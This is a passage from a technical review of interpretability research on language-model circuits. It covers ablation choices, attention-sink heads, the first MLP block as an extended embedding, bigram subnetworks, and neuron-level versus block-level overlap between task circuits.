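Li and Subramani normally ablate a circuit by setting its components to zero. To check whether this choice matters, they repeated the experiments using each component's average output over the task's corrupted prompts instead. They recorded the accuracy loss for 180 combinations of model, task and ablated circuit. With the standard cut-offs, the losses under the two kinds of ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for both EAP-IG and RelP circuits. Average necessity also hardly changed. For EAP-IG, it was 0.56 with zero ablation and 0.59 with mean ablation.

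The high correlation suggests that the circuits matter mostly because of what varies between prompts, as their selection method would lead us to expect. If zeroing were harmful mainly because it removes constant support, replacing components with their averages should have been much less harmful, and the gap should have varied with how much constant support each circuit provided, which would have lowered the correlation.

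The check provides little evidence about discovery, though, because it applies both ablations to circuits already found using attribution. Those circuits leave out components like T, for which zero and mean ablation would differ most. Researchers who searched for components by zeroing them one at a time could still get a different list.

### Where the cut falls

The size of the circuit also affects which components appear to recur. In Llama 3.2 3B, under EAP-IG, the results for different cuts are as follows:

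| Share kept per example | Components kept per example | Shared by an average pair | MLP blocks as share of circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 2.5 of 10 | 82% |
| 5% | 35 | 17 of 39 | 64% |
| 10% | 70 | 30 of 87 | 34% |
| 20% | 140 | 77 of 185 | 19% |

MLP blocks mostly rank first and attention heads later. A researcher who kept only the top 1% would conclude that generic components are nearly all MLP blocks, while one who kept 20% would also find many recurring heads. The overlap rises from about 0.26 to 0.44, drops to 0.35 as more heads enter, then rises to 0.42. Random picks would also overlap more at 20% (about 0.11, against 0.05 at 10%), so some of the last increase is expected by chance.

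A second cut-off sets the number of examples in which a component must be selected. When Li and Subramani require a component to be selected in every example instead of half of them, EAP-IG circuits shrink to roughly a third of their size, but in most models the overlap between different tasks' circuits stays about the same. Under RelP, the overlap falls from about 0.38 to almost zero. Whether tasks share a core of components present on every prompt therefore depends on the scoring method.

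Many other studies average each edge's score over all the examples and keep the top edges. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what averaging does when the examples need different mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with entity binding (remembering which object is in which box) and found one circuit for the mixture in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on binding, and the one found on binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, but these shared edges weren't enough for either circuit to do the other's task.

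Circuits can differ even within a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that models use different circuits for different phrasings of a task, so finding a complete circuit for the task may be impossible. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as IOI with two people and with three. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs. Edge overlap predicted this poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction.

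Rai and colleagues respond by grouping examples with similar attribution scores before looking for a circuit. The way researchers combine scores from different phrasings also affects which components recur. Averaging can keep a component that scores very highly on one phrasing and not at all on the others. A rule that requires most examples to agree removes that component and keeps those that score on every phrasing. These are also the components most likely to appear in the circuits of other tasks.

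## Why do attention-sink heads appear in circuits if they write so little?

A head that sends most of its attention to the first token usually adds very little to the residual stream. L4H10 is such a head, yet it appears in all six task circuits of Llama 3.2 3B. This is surprising because attribution scores pick out components whose output changes between the clean and corrupted prompts, and a sink head has little output to change.

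### How a head does nothing

An attention head gives a score s to every token it can see and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

> weight on token j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

A head's attention weights are all positive and sum to one, so it can't give every token a weight of zero. This is a problem when no token is relevant, because the head still has to attend to some of them, and it adds whatever it reads to the residual stream.

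Models get around this by using a token that has almost nothing to read. The vector that a head takes from a token, before averaging, is the token's *value*. Suppose the first token's value has a norm (length) of 0.1, the other values have norms of 10, and the head puts 0.95 of its attention on the first token. The norm of the output is then at most

> 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.595

or about 0.6, compared with up to 10 for a head that reads only the other tokens. Most of the 0.6 comes from the 5% of attention that goes elsewhere.

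Real models show this pattern. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, measured the first token's value in several models and found norms close to zero. Setting the value to exactly zero made almost no difference to performance. They also point out that if the sink's value is negligible, the head's output simplifies to

> output ≈ (1 − weight on the sink) × average of the other values

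where the average uses the head's relative weights on the other tokens. The sink weight works like a volume control. At 0.95 the head runs at 5% of full strength, and at 0.2 it runs at 80%.

In principle, a head could also produce nothing by spreading its attention over values that cancel out. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that this stops being an option once attention is concentrated enough. Their no-op lemma concerns a head that puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on one token and whose output has a norm of at most δ. If no value has a norm above V, the sink's value must satisfy

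> norm of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

The other tokens together contribute at most εV, so the sink's contribution can't exceed δ + εV, and dividing by the sink's weight gives the bound. In the example above, ε is 0.05, V is 10 and δ is 0.6, so the sink's value is at most about 1.16. The bound shrinks to zero as ε and δ do.

Fesser and colleagues then trained a small one-head model in which some tokens needed an update from attention and others had to stay unchanged. Tokens that needed no update put 99.3% of their attention on a dedicated first token, the sink, while the others put 1.2% there. The sink's value vector had a norm of 0.063, against 7.9 for ordinary values. Zeroing the sink's value left the model's error at 0.019, but replacing it with an ordinary value raised the error to 0.50. Attention to the sink could therefore carry a large update, and the output was small only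 because the sink's value was small.

### Sinks that carry something

Some sinks have values of ordinary size. Fesser and colleagues call these *broadcast* sinks, because a head that attends to one from many positions adds nearly the same vector at all of them. They look the same as sinks with small values in an attention map, since both appear as a bright column at one token. Fesser and colleagues tell them apart by checking the size of the sink's value and whether the updates at different positions all point in the same direction.

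They found both kinds in vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of tokens of text. In one large model, sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had values less than a fifth of the usual size, while those in deeper layers had ordinary values and broadcast them. These experiments didn't include language models, where a broadcast from the first token would be more limited. The first token in a language model can't attend to the rest of the prompt, so its value can't hold any information about it. A head could only broadcast a fixed vector from that token, scaled up or down.

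### Does softmax make sinks unavoidable?

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) shows that models can solve one type of task only by learning a sink. Sinks are therefore not always a by-product of training that another solution could replace. In this task, each sequence starts with a beginning-of-text token and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the first. Everywhere else, it must output zero.

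For any ε > 0, a one-layer softmax model with low enough worst-case error must put at least 1 − ε of its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must do this at some non-trigger position.

The proof works because the model uses the same values for both parts of the task. At the trigger, the output depends on the content of the ordinary tokens, so their values must preserve that content. At any other position, the output should be zero, and attending to an ordinary token would add its content to the output, while attending to the first token would not because it has no content to add.

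ReLU attention replaces the softmax with the larger of zero and the raw score, divided by the number of positions, so every weight can be zero at once. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that does the task perfectly with no attention on the first token. Trained models also developed strong sinks under softmax and none under ReLU.

The theorems cover only one kind of task and models made only of attention layers. They explain why a sink can be unavoidable, but a sink in a full language model may have other causes.

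### Why a pure sink head should score near zero

Outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts cancel at every position before the first token that differs. If both prompts begin with the same token, its value vector is therefore the same on both, in every head and every layer. A beginning-of-text marker guarantees a shared first token for any pair of prompts. Without a marker, the first token's value vectors differ if the corruption changes the opening word, as it might in a prompt that starts with a name.

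If a head puts 0.95 of its attention on the first token in both prompts, that token's contribution cancels when we subtract one output from the other. The other tokens' contribution has a norm of at most 0.5 on each prompt, so the outputs differ by at most 1. The outputs of a head that attends only to ordinary tokens could differ by up to 20. If the slopes were equal, the sink head's highest possible score would be a twentieth of the other head's.

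L4H10 nevertheless scored high enough to enter all six circuits. There are three ways in which a sink head, or something connected with sinks, could end up in so many circuits:

- The head is active at a few positions, and those positions matter.
- The head's output is constant but the model needs it, so zeroing the head does damage.
- The component in the circuit is one that creates the sink, and the heads that attend to the sink are a separate matter.

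### Active at a few positions

L4H10 is mostly a sink head, but almost a quarter of its attention goes to other tokens, and about half of that goes to parts of the template outside the body of the prompt. Li and Subramani measured this only from the last position, whereas the attribution score adds up contributions from every position. The head could therefore write very little where the answer starts but much more at earlier positions.

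The head's output can also change even if the first token's value stays the same, because the weight on the first token depends on the position doing the attending. Suppose the weight is 0.95 on the clean prompt and 0.60 on the corrupted one. With the values used above, the norm of the output can rise from at most 0.6 to as much as 4.1. The head would then get a sizeable score for writing more on the corrupted prompt.

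Ran-Milo describes two heads that switch in this way, both from other studies. Barbero and colleagues (2025) found a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Guo and colleagues (2024) found one in Llama 2 7B that attends to many tokens in GitHub code but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia text. Guo and colleagues also found that zeroing a head that was dormant on Wikipedia text didn't affect how well the model predicted that text.

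Whether a head that is dormant on most text looks generic depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose researchers build six circuits, one per task, and the code head enters a circuit whenever the task involves code. Its inclusion frequency is 0 if none of the tasks involve code, 0.5 if three do, and 1 if all six do. In the last case, the head counts as generic despite being dormant on most text.

L4H10 appears in circuits for addition, logic, sentences about people and science questions, so whatever activates it would have to be common to all of these, such as punctuation or prompt layout. The most plausible explanation is still that this head is active at a few positions, because that is the only one of the three explanations that could give a sink head a high attribution score. Li and Subramani didn't test this, which would mean splitting the head's score by position and checking where it attends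 at the positions that contribute most.

### A constant output that the model needs

A sink head could write a constant output that later components rely on, like component T in the worked IOI example. That can't be how L4H10 got into the circuits, because attribution misses constant outputs, but it could explain why sink heads appear on lists that researchers compile by zeroing components.

Broadcast sinks in vision transformers fit this description. When Fesser and colleagues zeroed a broadcast sink's value, the model's final representation of the image changed substantially. Replacing it with a sink's value from a different image had much less effect, so the later layers depended on information that was largely the same for every image. For sinks with near-zero values, neither change had much effect.

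If language models also depended on constant outputs from their sink heads, removing those heads would substantially hurt performance. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by how much attention they give the beginning-of-text token and permanently removed the top 12.5% or 25%, leaving the first and last layers intact. They zeroed each removed head's part of the output matrix, which is the same as zeroing the head's output.

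The table shows results before and after removal. Accuracy is the average over eight multiple-choice benchmarks. One of these, MMLU, is a broad exam on academic and professional subjects and also has its own column. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Heads removed | Average accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 59.7% → 59.4% | 10.2 → 11.3 |
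| Qwen3 4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 70.1% → 69.0% | 17.3 → 19.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 74.1% → 71.1% | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 65.3% → 52.4% | 7.7 → 20.6 |

Removing an eighth of the heads lowers average accuracy by less than a percentage point in the two 4B models. This is strong evidence that the models don't badly need a constant output from attention-sink heads, at least from those that attend most to the sink.

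Llama 3.1 8B fared much worse. Its perplexity almost tripled and it lost 13 points on MMLU, although its average accuracy stayed higher than with the two other pruning methods Sok and colleagues tried. One of those methods, which uses weights and activations to choose what to remove, raised perplexity only to 10.8. Some of this model's sink heads evidently help it predict text. They may supply a constant output that the model needs, or they may be active on some text but dormant on the benchmark questions used to rank them.

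Sok and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. Removing a head with a high sink score rarely made any difference, particularly in the deeper layers, where most of these heads are. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, some early layers also had high sink scores, and removing heads there occasionally reduced accuracy. L4H10 is in an early layer of a smaller model in the same family, so the result for deep sink heads may not apply to it.

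### Idle heads are not always sink heads

Attention to the first token is also an imperfect guide to which heads are idle. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve ways to identify inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They zeroed the heads each method picked out and measured accuracy on MMLU. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

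For most models, the best way to find inactive heads was to look for heads with a small output compared with the other heads in their layer. This method ranked first in eight models and in the top three in 13. Looking only for heads that attend to the first token would have missed inactive heads that make up, on average, more than 7% of all heads. For example, a head with no sink at the first token can still produce almost no output if it attends to several tokens with small value vectors.

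Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose which heads to zero separately for each input. A head zeroed on one question could be active on the next, so their 12% is the share of heads that are idle on a given input. Sok and colleagues removed the same heads for every input, which is a harder test and explains why some of their losses were larger. The per-input result matters for circuit analysis because it means a head can be expendable on the prompts for one task and necessary for another.

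### The sink matters more than the heads that use it

Removing the sink does far more harm than removing most sink heads. Sok and colleagues cite Barbero and colleagues' finding that models trained with a beginning-of-text token get substantially worse if that token is missing at inference. This is probably because the heads are still there and their attention weights must still sum to one, so attention that used to go to a near-zero value vector now goes to ordinary tokens and adds unwanted content to the residual stream.

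When Fesser and colleagues blocked attention to the sink in their one-head model and let the other weights grow to compensate, the error rose from 0.019 to 0.14. In vision transformers, blocking attention to near-zero sinks was also much more disruptive than zeroing the sinks' values.

So a component that creates the sink could be needed on every prompt even if few of the heads that use the sink are. The best-known candidate for what such a component writes comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024), which found that a few activations in a model can be as much as 100,000 times larger than the others. These massive activations often occur at the first token, stay roughly the same whatever the input, and act as bias terms that the model can't function without. They also concentrate attention on the tokens where they occur.

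An attention head scores a token by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from the token. As Fesser and colleagues explain, a very large activation at the sink can dominate this comparison if it lies in a direction that the queries respond to. The sink then scores higher than any other token. Some early component has to write that activation, and many later heads would depend on it. If that component were an MLP block, this dependence might seem to explain why the block recurs in circuits.

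However, a component gets no attribution score for building the sink, because it writes the same thing at the first position on both prompts. An MLP block that builds the sink can therefore enter a circuit only because of what it does at later positions, such as processing the digits of a sum.

Ablation could still make a block look important for the wrong reason. Li and Subramani zero a block at every position. If a block was included in the addition circuit because it processes digits, but it also creates the attention sink, zeroing it would disrupt sink heads throughout the model and hurt performance on all six tasks.

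Their check with mean ablation helps rule out the loss of the sink as the main cause of the damage. They took a separate average for each token position. In a model whose prompts all start with the same marker, the average at the first position is the normal output, so mean ablation leaves the sink intact. Yet mean ablation did about as much harm as zeroing, so the circuits matter mostly for what they do after the first token. The check could miss some of the harm from losing the sink if both kinds of ablation had already reduced accuracy as far as it could fall.

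### Models that don't need a first-token sink

Every model in the two studies that counted recurring components uses ordinary softmax attention. Some newer models don't. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4 add a learned number to the bottom of the softmax:

> weight on token j = exp(s_j) / (Σ exp(s_k) + exp(sink))

The weights on real tokens can now sum to much less than one. The learned sink has no value vector, so attention to it adds exactly nothing. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and its successors Qwen3.5 and 3.6 instead multiply each head's output by a gate between zero and one, which the model computes from the current token.

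Fu and colleagues found that heads in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next no longer concentrate on the first token, but many are still mostly idle. The team measured how open each head was on average, using the gate value in models with gates and one minus the sink weight in the others. In both models, as in Llama 3.1 8B, some heads were consistently open and many others were almost shut. The team also trained small models with each type of attention, and in all of them the imbalance between heads grew early in training and then levelled off. Searching for dormant heads by their attention to the first token would therefore miss nearly all of those in GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next.

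Gating may also change which kind of sink a model has. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gated attention, the average number of sinks with near-zero values fell from 0.25 per image to zero, while the number of broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.8. If language models respond the same way, gated models could have more heads with constant outputs, which attribution misses but zeroing reveals.

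Models with a learned sink would help test why heads like L4H10 recur across circuits. A learned sink adds no constant vector to a head's output, and no early component has to build the sink. If mostly dormant heads still appeared in many of these models' circuits, the most likely reason would be that they are active at a few positions that matter.

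## What do the early layers do that every task needs?

A model has to identify which tokens are in the prompt before it can add two numbers or finish a sentence with the right name. The early layers do much of this processing. That is a good explanation for why circuits share the first MLP block, but it can't explain all the shared MLP blocks, because they sit at all depths.

### The first MLP block as an extended embedding

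A token's embedding is the vector that the model looks up for it. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP block (MLP 0) seems to continue this lookup. It adds a second vector to the residual stream, and later layers mostly use that vector to identify the token at a position. Researchers describe MLP 0 as an *extended embedding*.

Some informal evidence comes from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that researchers use to look inside models. Its author took four IOI sentences in two versions each and put clean outputs into corrupted runs, one layer and one position at a time. Restoring an MLP block's output barely helped, except for MLP 0 at the second name, which mattered a lot. He thinks this has little to do with IOI specifically, because researchers have often seen that ablating MLP 0 ruins GPT-2 small's performance in general. His best guess is that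 MLP 0 acts as an extended embedding, but he considers the evidence only suggestive.

He also guesses that the cause is GPT-2 small's use of one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn final vectors into logits. These jobs are not inverses of each other, so the model may use some of its parameters to compensate for sharing the matrix.

We can't settle the matter from the IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP block running when they built it. The greater-than study is more useful. Hanna and colleagues traced how the start year gets from its own position to the heads that copy it to the end of the sentence. They used path patching, which replaces a component's output along one chosen route and leaves its other effects alone. What the heads copied depended mostly on the first four MLP blocks and three heads in the first layer. They then found that no first-layer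 head mattered to MLP 0, and concluded that it relies mainly on the token embeddings. A circuit extended to include these early parts kept 98.3% of the smaller circuit's performance.

This is what we would expect if MLP 0 extends the embedding, but it doesn't show that MLP 0 ignores context. The two prompts are identical up to the last two digits of the start year, so anything MLP 0 picked up from earlier tokens would have mostly cancelled. The tutorial's author suspects that the first attention layer does little, but here three of its heads help to pass on the year.

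### One changed name

The IOI prompt pair shows why such a block scores highly. The prompts differ only in the name in the second clause, which is "John" in the clean prompt and "Mary" in the corrupted one. Before the first layer, the two runs therefore differ only in that token's embedding.

That difference can reach later layers in three ways:

- It stays in the residual stream as part of the embedding.
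- First-layer heads read it and write something different, at that position or a later one.
- MLP 0 reads it and writes a different vector at that position.

MLP 0's output has to change unless the block treats the two names identically. How high it scores depends on how much later layers use its output. Suppose a later head reads the second name as a single number, 1 for "John" and −1 for "Mary", and the logit difference is 3.5 times that number. The head gets part of the number from MLP 0 and the rest from the original embedding. Patching MLP 0 with its corrupted output then has these effects:

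| Share read from MLP 0 | Logit difference before | After patching MLP 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.5 | −2.1 | −5.6 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 2.1 | −1.4 |

Corrupting the whole prompt would change the logit difference by −7. In the first row, patching one block produces four fifths of that change. If the extended-embedding account is right, GPT-2 small resembles the first row.

The same calculation applies to any task in which later layers get the changed token's identity from MLP 0. A name mover head, however, scores highly only on tasks that involve copying.

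The score also comes from a particular place in the prompt. At the final "to", both runs have the same token, so MLP 0's output can differ only through the information first-layer heads move from the changed name. This fits the TransformerLens result, in which the block mattered at the second name.

### Evidence from other models

In Pythia, a family of open models built for research, the first MLP block is an extended embedding by design. Attention and MLP run in parallel in each layer and take the same input, so the first MLP block receives nothing from attention heads and its output depends only on the current token. One could compute that output once for every token in the vocabulary and replace the block with a lookup table.

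Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested how much models rely on individual layers by deleting layers and swapping neighbouring ones. They used four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and a million tokens of text. The models usually kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, but removing the first layer was catastrophic in both families and left the models extremely uncertain about the next token. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer.

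Deleting a layer removes both its attention heads and its MLP block, so this experiment doesn't show which of them the model needs. Some of the damage may also come from giving later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. But deleting a middle layer does that too, and models still perform fairly well.

Pythia models use separate matrices for reading tokens in and producing logits, so GPT-2's shared matrix can't be the only reason first layers matter so much.

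None of these experiments used the Gemma, Llama or Qwen models in which Li and Subramani counted recurring components. In any model, the first MLP block's output has to change when a token changes, but how heavily later layers depend on that change could differ between model families.

### Joining neighbouring tokens

When a word or a person's name is split into several tokens, the model needs to combine them, a step called detokenization. Lad and colleagues think this is the first of four stages that language models go through. The later stages build up features, turn them into predictions and sharpen the result.

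As evidence for the first stage, Lad and colleagues report that heads in early layers give more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later heads do. Heads also add more to the residual stream, relative to MLP blocks, in the first few layers. These are averages over whole layers, and they say the stages overlap, so the scheme doesn't identify which components are responsible.

Ferrando and Voita identified specific heads in Llama 2 7B. They ran the model on 1,000 sentences of web text from a dataset called C4 and measured importance with information flow routes, which rate a component by how much of the running total it supplies. They defined two kinds of head by where their influence comes from, because attention weights can be high on tokens that contribute almost nothing:

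- A *previous-token head* takes more than half of its influence from the token just before, in at least 70% of cases.
- A *subword-merging head* takes more than half of its influence from earlier pieces of the same word when it is at a later piece, in at least 70% of cases. At the first piece of a word, it has almost no influence. Heads that already count as previous-token heads are excluded.

Almost all the previous-token heads were by far the most important heads in their layers. The subword-merging heads were also among the most important in the lower layers, where they were found, but they mattered mainly for later pieces of a word. By contrast, the heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on ordinary web text.

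Early processing also seems to set up some attention sinks. Ferrando and Voita found that at the first full stop in a text, heads and MLP blocks added almost nothing except in the first few and last few layers. For later tokens, that position acted like the beginning-of-text token. This happened even in "St. Thomas", where the full stop doesn't end a sentence. They cite concurrent work by Cancedda (2024) suggesting that an early MLP block causes this by writing in a particular set of directions.

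### Why these heads can be missing from circuits

A task's circuit may leave out a head that the model needs for much ordinary text. Subword-merging heads, for example, do little at a single-token name, and researchers often choose such names on purpose. The TransformerLens tutorial uses them so that the names line up across prompts. A set of circuits built from such prompts could omit subword-merging heads altogether.

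Previous-token heads can also disappear when their output is the same in both prompts. The IOI circuit includes some because its induction heads use them. At the word "went", a previous-token head records that "John" came just before, and when "John" appears again, an induction head can use this record to find the earlier occurrence. But both prompts begin with "When Mary and John went", so the record is identical and contributes zero to the previous-token head's score.

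The same head also records the second name at "gave", where the prompts do differ. In the tutorial, restoring layers there made essentially no difference to the answer. The tutorial's search, which changed only the second name, found induction heads and a duplicate detector but no previous-token heads, though it looked only for the strongest heads. Also changing the names in the first clause could give the previous-token heads a score.

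Ferrando and Voita likewise found that previous-token heads in GPT-2 small were important on their contrasting prompts as well as on the IOI ones.

Splitting a model into heads may hide previous-token behaviour further. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, broke the weight matrices of a small language model into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They trained the pieces to meet three conditions:

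- Together they add up to the original weights.
- Only a few are needed on any one input.
- The rest can be removed in any combination, even one chosen to do as much damage as possible, without much effect on the output.

In the attention layers, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces typically spanned several heads. They describe previous-token behaviour as one of the operations distributed this way. Their model has only four layers and 67 million parameters, so larger models may distribute these operations differently.

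When several heads share an operation, counting heads can understate how often the operation recurs. Suppose the operation has a total score of 1, divided equally among four heads, and a head needs a score of at least 0.3 to be included in a circuit. Each head scores 0.25, so none is included, but a single head doing all the work would be.

### The weights behind the simplest predictions

The simplest useful thing a language model can do is predict the next token from the current one alone. After "San", for example, it might predict "Francisco". A bigram model is a table of these next-token probabilities. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for small sets of weights inside GPT-2 and Pythia models that make these predictions when all other weights are set to zero.

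They froze each model and trained a mask, a number between zero and one for every weight. Training pushed the numbers towards the two extremes, so that in the end each weight was either kept or removed. The mask was trained to minimise

> loss = cross-entropy(bigram probabilities, masked model's predictions) + λ × (sum of mask values / number of weights)

The first term is lower when the masked model behaves more like a bigram model. The second term penalises every weight kept, scaled by λ. The mask leaves the embeddings, the final matrix that produces logits and the normalisation weights in place.

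In all the models, which had up to a billion parameters, the best subnetwork's errors had a correlation above 0.95 with a bigram model's errors, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. Performance levelled off once the subnetwork had about 10 million weights, regardless of the model's size. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the non-embedding weights reached a correlation of 0.959. The first MLP block held the largest share of the subnetwork.

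Removing the bigram subnetwork from the full model severely damaged next-token prediction, and models just repeated one frequent token. Chang and Bergen found similar damage to prediction when they instead removed a slightly larger set of weights, which they had trained to imitate the full model with as few weights as possible. Removing a random set the size of the bigram subnetwork, spread over the model in the same way, had almost no effect, so the damage depends on which weights are removed and not just on the first block losing a few.

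The location of the subnetwork is weaker evidence, because the masking method seems to favour the first MLP block regardless of what the model has learned. Chang and Bergen also trained masks on models with random weights, and those subnetworks were concentrated in the same block, though they matched bigram predictions less well.

### Identity or prediction?

The first layer's output may be closer to a guess about the next token than to a label for the current one. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's activations to the token embeddings and to the final activations, then measured how much each map rotated the activations. Over the first layer of GPT-2 large, the median rotation to the embeddings rose from 0 to 56 degrees, while the rotation to the final activations fell from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees.

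This is consistent with the extended-embedding account. A bigram prediction depends only on the current token, so a later head can also use a vector that encodes which tokens tend to follow "John" to identify the current token as "John". But the name "extended embedding" is slightly misleading, because the first layer appears to change the kind of information in the stream as well as add to it.

### A base for other circuits?

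Chang and Bergen propose the bigram subnetwork as a minimal circuit on which researchers can build. They suggest testing a circuit by adding it to a bigram subnetwork and seeing how the predictions change, instead of testing it with everything else ablated. The starting point would then be a simple behaviour that researchers understand and that gives a prediction for any input.

The bigram subnetwork is a good candidate for a common baseline, but there is less reason to think that every other circuit builds on it. The removal experiments measured general next-token prediction, not performance on particular tasks, and Chang and Bergen leave adding task circuits to later research.

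A mask trained on bigram prediction might remove weights that IOI needs. Much the same words follow "Mary" and "John" in ordinary text, so removing the weights that distinguish the two names would have little effect on bigram prediction. IOI, however, depends on that distinction. The original embeddings would still contain it, but if the IOI heads normally read it from the full output of MLP 0, they might not be able to use it in the reduced model.

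A bigram subnetwork consists of individual weights, but the circuits that researchers have compared across tasks mostly consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. So even if MLP 0 appears in every circuit, that doesn't show that every task uses the bigram weights inside it.

### Needed by every task, but not constant

These early components carry the content that each task works on, unlike constant support such as component T. For example, MLP 0's output at the second name depends on whether the token there is "John" or "Mary". Mean ablation, which replaces that output with an average over many names, would remove this information, but it has no effect on T.

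Some of MLP 0's output behaves like constant support. At the last position of the IOI prompts, MLP 0 helps predict what usually follows "to". That prediction is nearly the same in both runs, so it adds little or nothing to the score. A circuit that lists MLP 0 as a single component doesn't distinguish this effect from what MLP 0 does at the second name.

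## Do tasks share whole MLP blocks or the neurons inside them?

Two tasks can share an MLP block without using any of the same neurons in it. If this is common, MLP blocks may appear in more circuits than attention heads do partly because a block is a much larger unit.

### One block, two sets of neurons

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, define an MLP neuron as one row of the block's first matrix together with the matching column of its second. The row sets how strongly the neuron responds to what is in the residual stream. The column is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by its activation. The block's output is the sum over its neurons:

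> block output = Σ hₙ wₙ

Here hₙ is the activation of neuron n and wₙ is its column. An attribution score is a change in output multiplied by a slope, so a block's score is likewise the sum of its neurons' scores, as long as nothing rescales the output before it reaches the residual stream.

Take a block with six neurons. Addition uses neurons 1 and 2, IOI uses neurons 3 and 4, and neither uses the last two:

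| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Whole block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |
| IOI | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 |

If a component needs a score of −1 or lower to enter a circuit, the block enters both tasks' circuits. The tasks share the block but none of its neurons. If we had split the six neurons into three pairs, as researchers split an attention layer into heads, the circuits would have shared no units.

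A block can score highly even when none of its neurons matters much. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, if each of a block's 8,192 neurons scored only −0.0002, their scores would add up to about −1.6.

Li and Subramani give a related reason for overlap, *superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if different features use some of the same units. For example, four neurons can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair of neurons and the features rarely occur together. A task that needs the feature on neurons 1 and 2 shares neuron 2 with a task that needs the feature on neurons 2 and 3. Superposition can therefore make tasks share single neurons as well as blocks, even if the tasks have no feature in common.

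### The same test with neurons

Li and Subramani repeated their circuit searches with single MLP neurons as the units, using the same cut-offs as for blocks and heads. Their five models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each.

They then measured each task's *specificity gap*, which is the accuracy the task loses when its own circuit is ablated minus the mean loss when other tasks' circuits are ablated. For neuron circuits, the average gap was 29.4 percentage points under EAP-IG and 26.8 under RelP, but for EAP-IG circuits of blocks and heads it was close to zero. With mean ablation, the gaps for neuron circuits were larger, at 36.1 and 30.7 points.

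IOI was an exception. Removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, possibly because IOI depends heavily on attention heads, which a circuit made only of MLP neurons can't include.

Neuron circuits also make up less of the model, so removing another task's circuit might do little damage because it removes so little. Size seems to matter, since the gap under EAP-IG fell to 18.1 points when Li and Subramani kept the top 30% on each example. But the gap was still large, even though the circuit for coloured objects in Llama 3.2 3B then contained about 18% of the model's neurons.

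The neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlapped. The Jaccard index was at most 0.19 for any pair in any model, except for the two sets of science questions, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. The low values partly reflect differences in circuit size. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit for the harder science questions has 200 neurons and the one for coloured objects has 6,767, so their index couldn't be higher than 0.03 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

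The overlap looks different when compared with chance. The table shows how many neurons each EAP-IG circuit in Llama 3.2 3B shares with each other circuit on average, and how many it would share if every circuit's neurons were picked at random.

| Task | Neurons in circuit | Shared with an average other circuit | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 916 | 51 | 9 |
| Boolean logic | 2,734 | 106 | 23 |
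| IOI | 1,553 | 89 | 15 |
| Coloured objects | 6,767 | 200 | 34 |
| Science questions, easier | 384 | 105 | 4 |
| Science questions, harder | 200 | 74 | 2 |

The two science circuits are similar to each other, which raises their averages. The other four still share four to six times as many neurons as expected by chance. So on average, most of a circuit's neurons don't appear in another circuit, but a small group recurs too often to be a coincidence.

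Some of this sharing may depend on subject matter. Han and colleagues (2026), as cited in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026), found that tasks in the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, share more task-relevant neurons than tasks in different domains.

### Neurons vary within a task too

On a typical example, about 4% of the selected neurons also belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 89% of the selected blocks and heads. When neurons had to be selected in 85% of a task's examples instead of half, almost none qualified.

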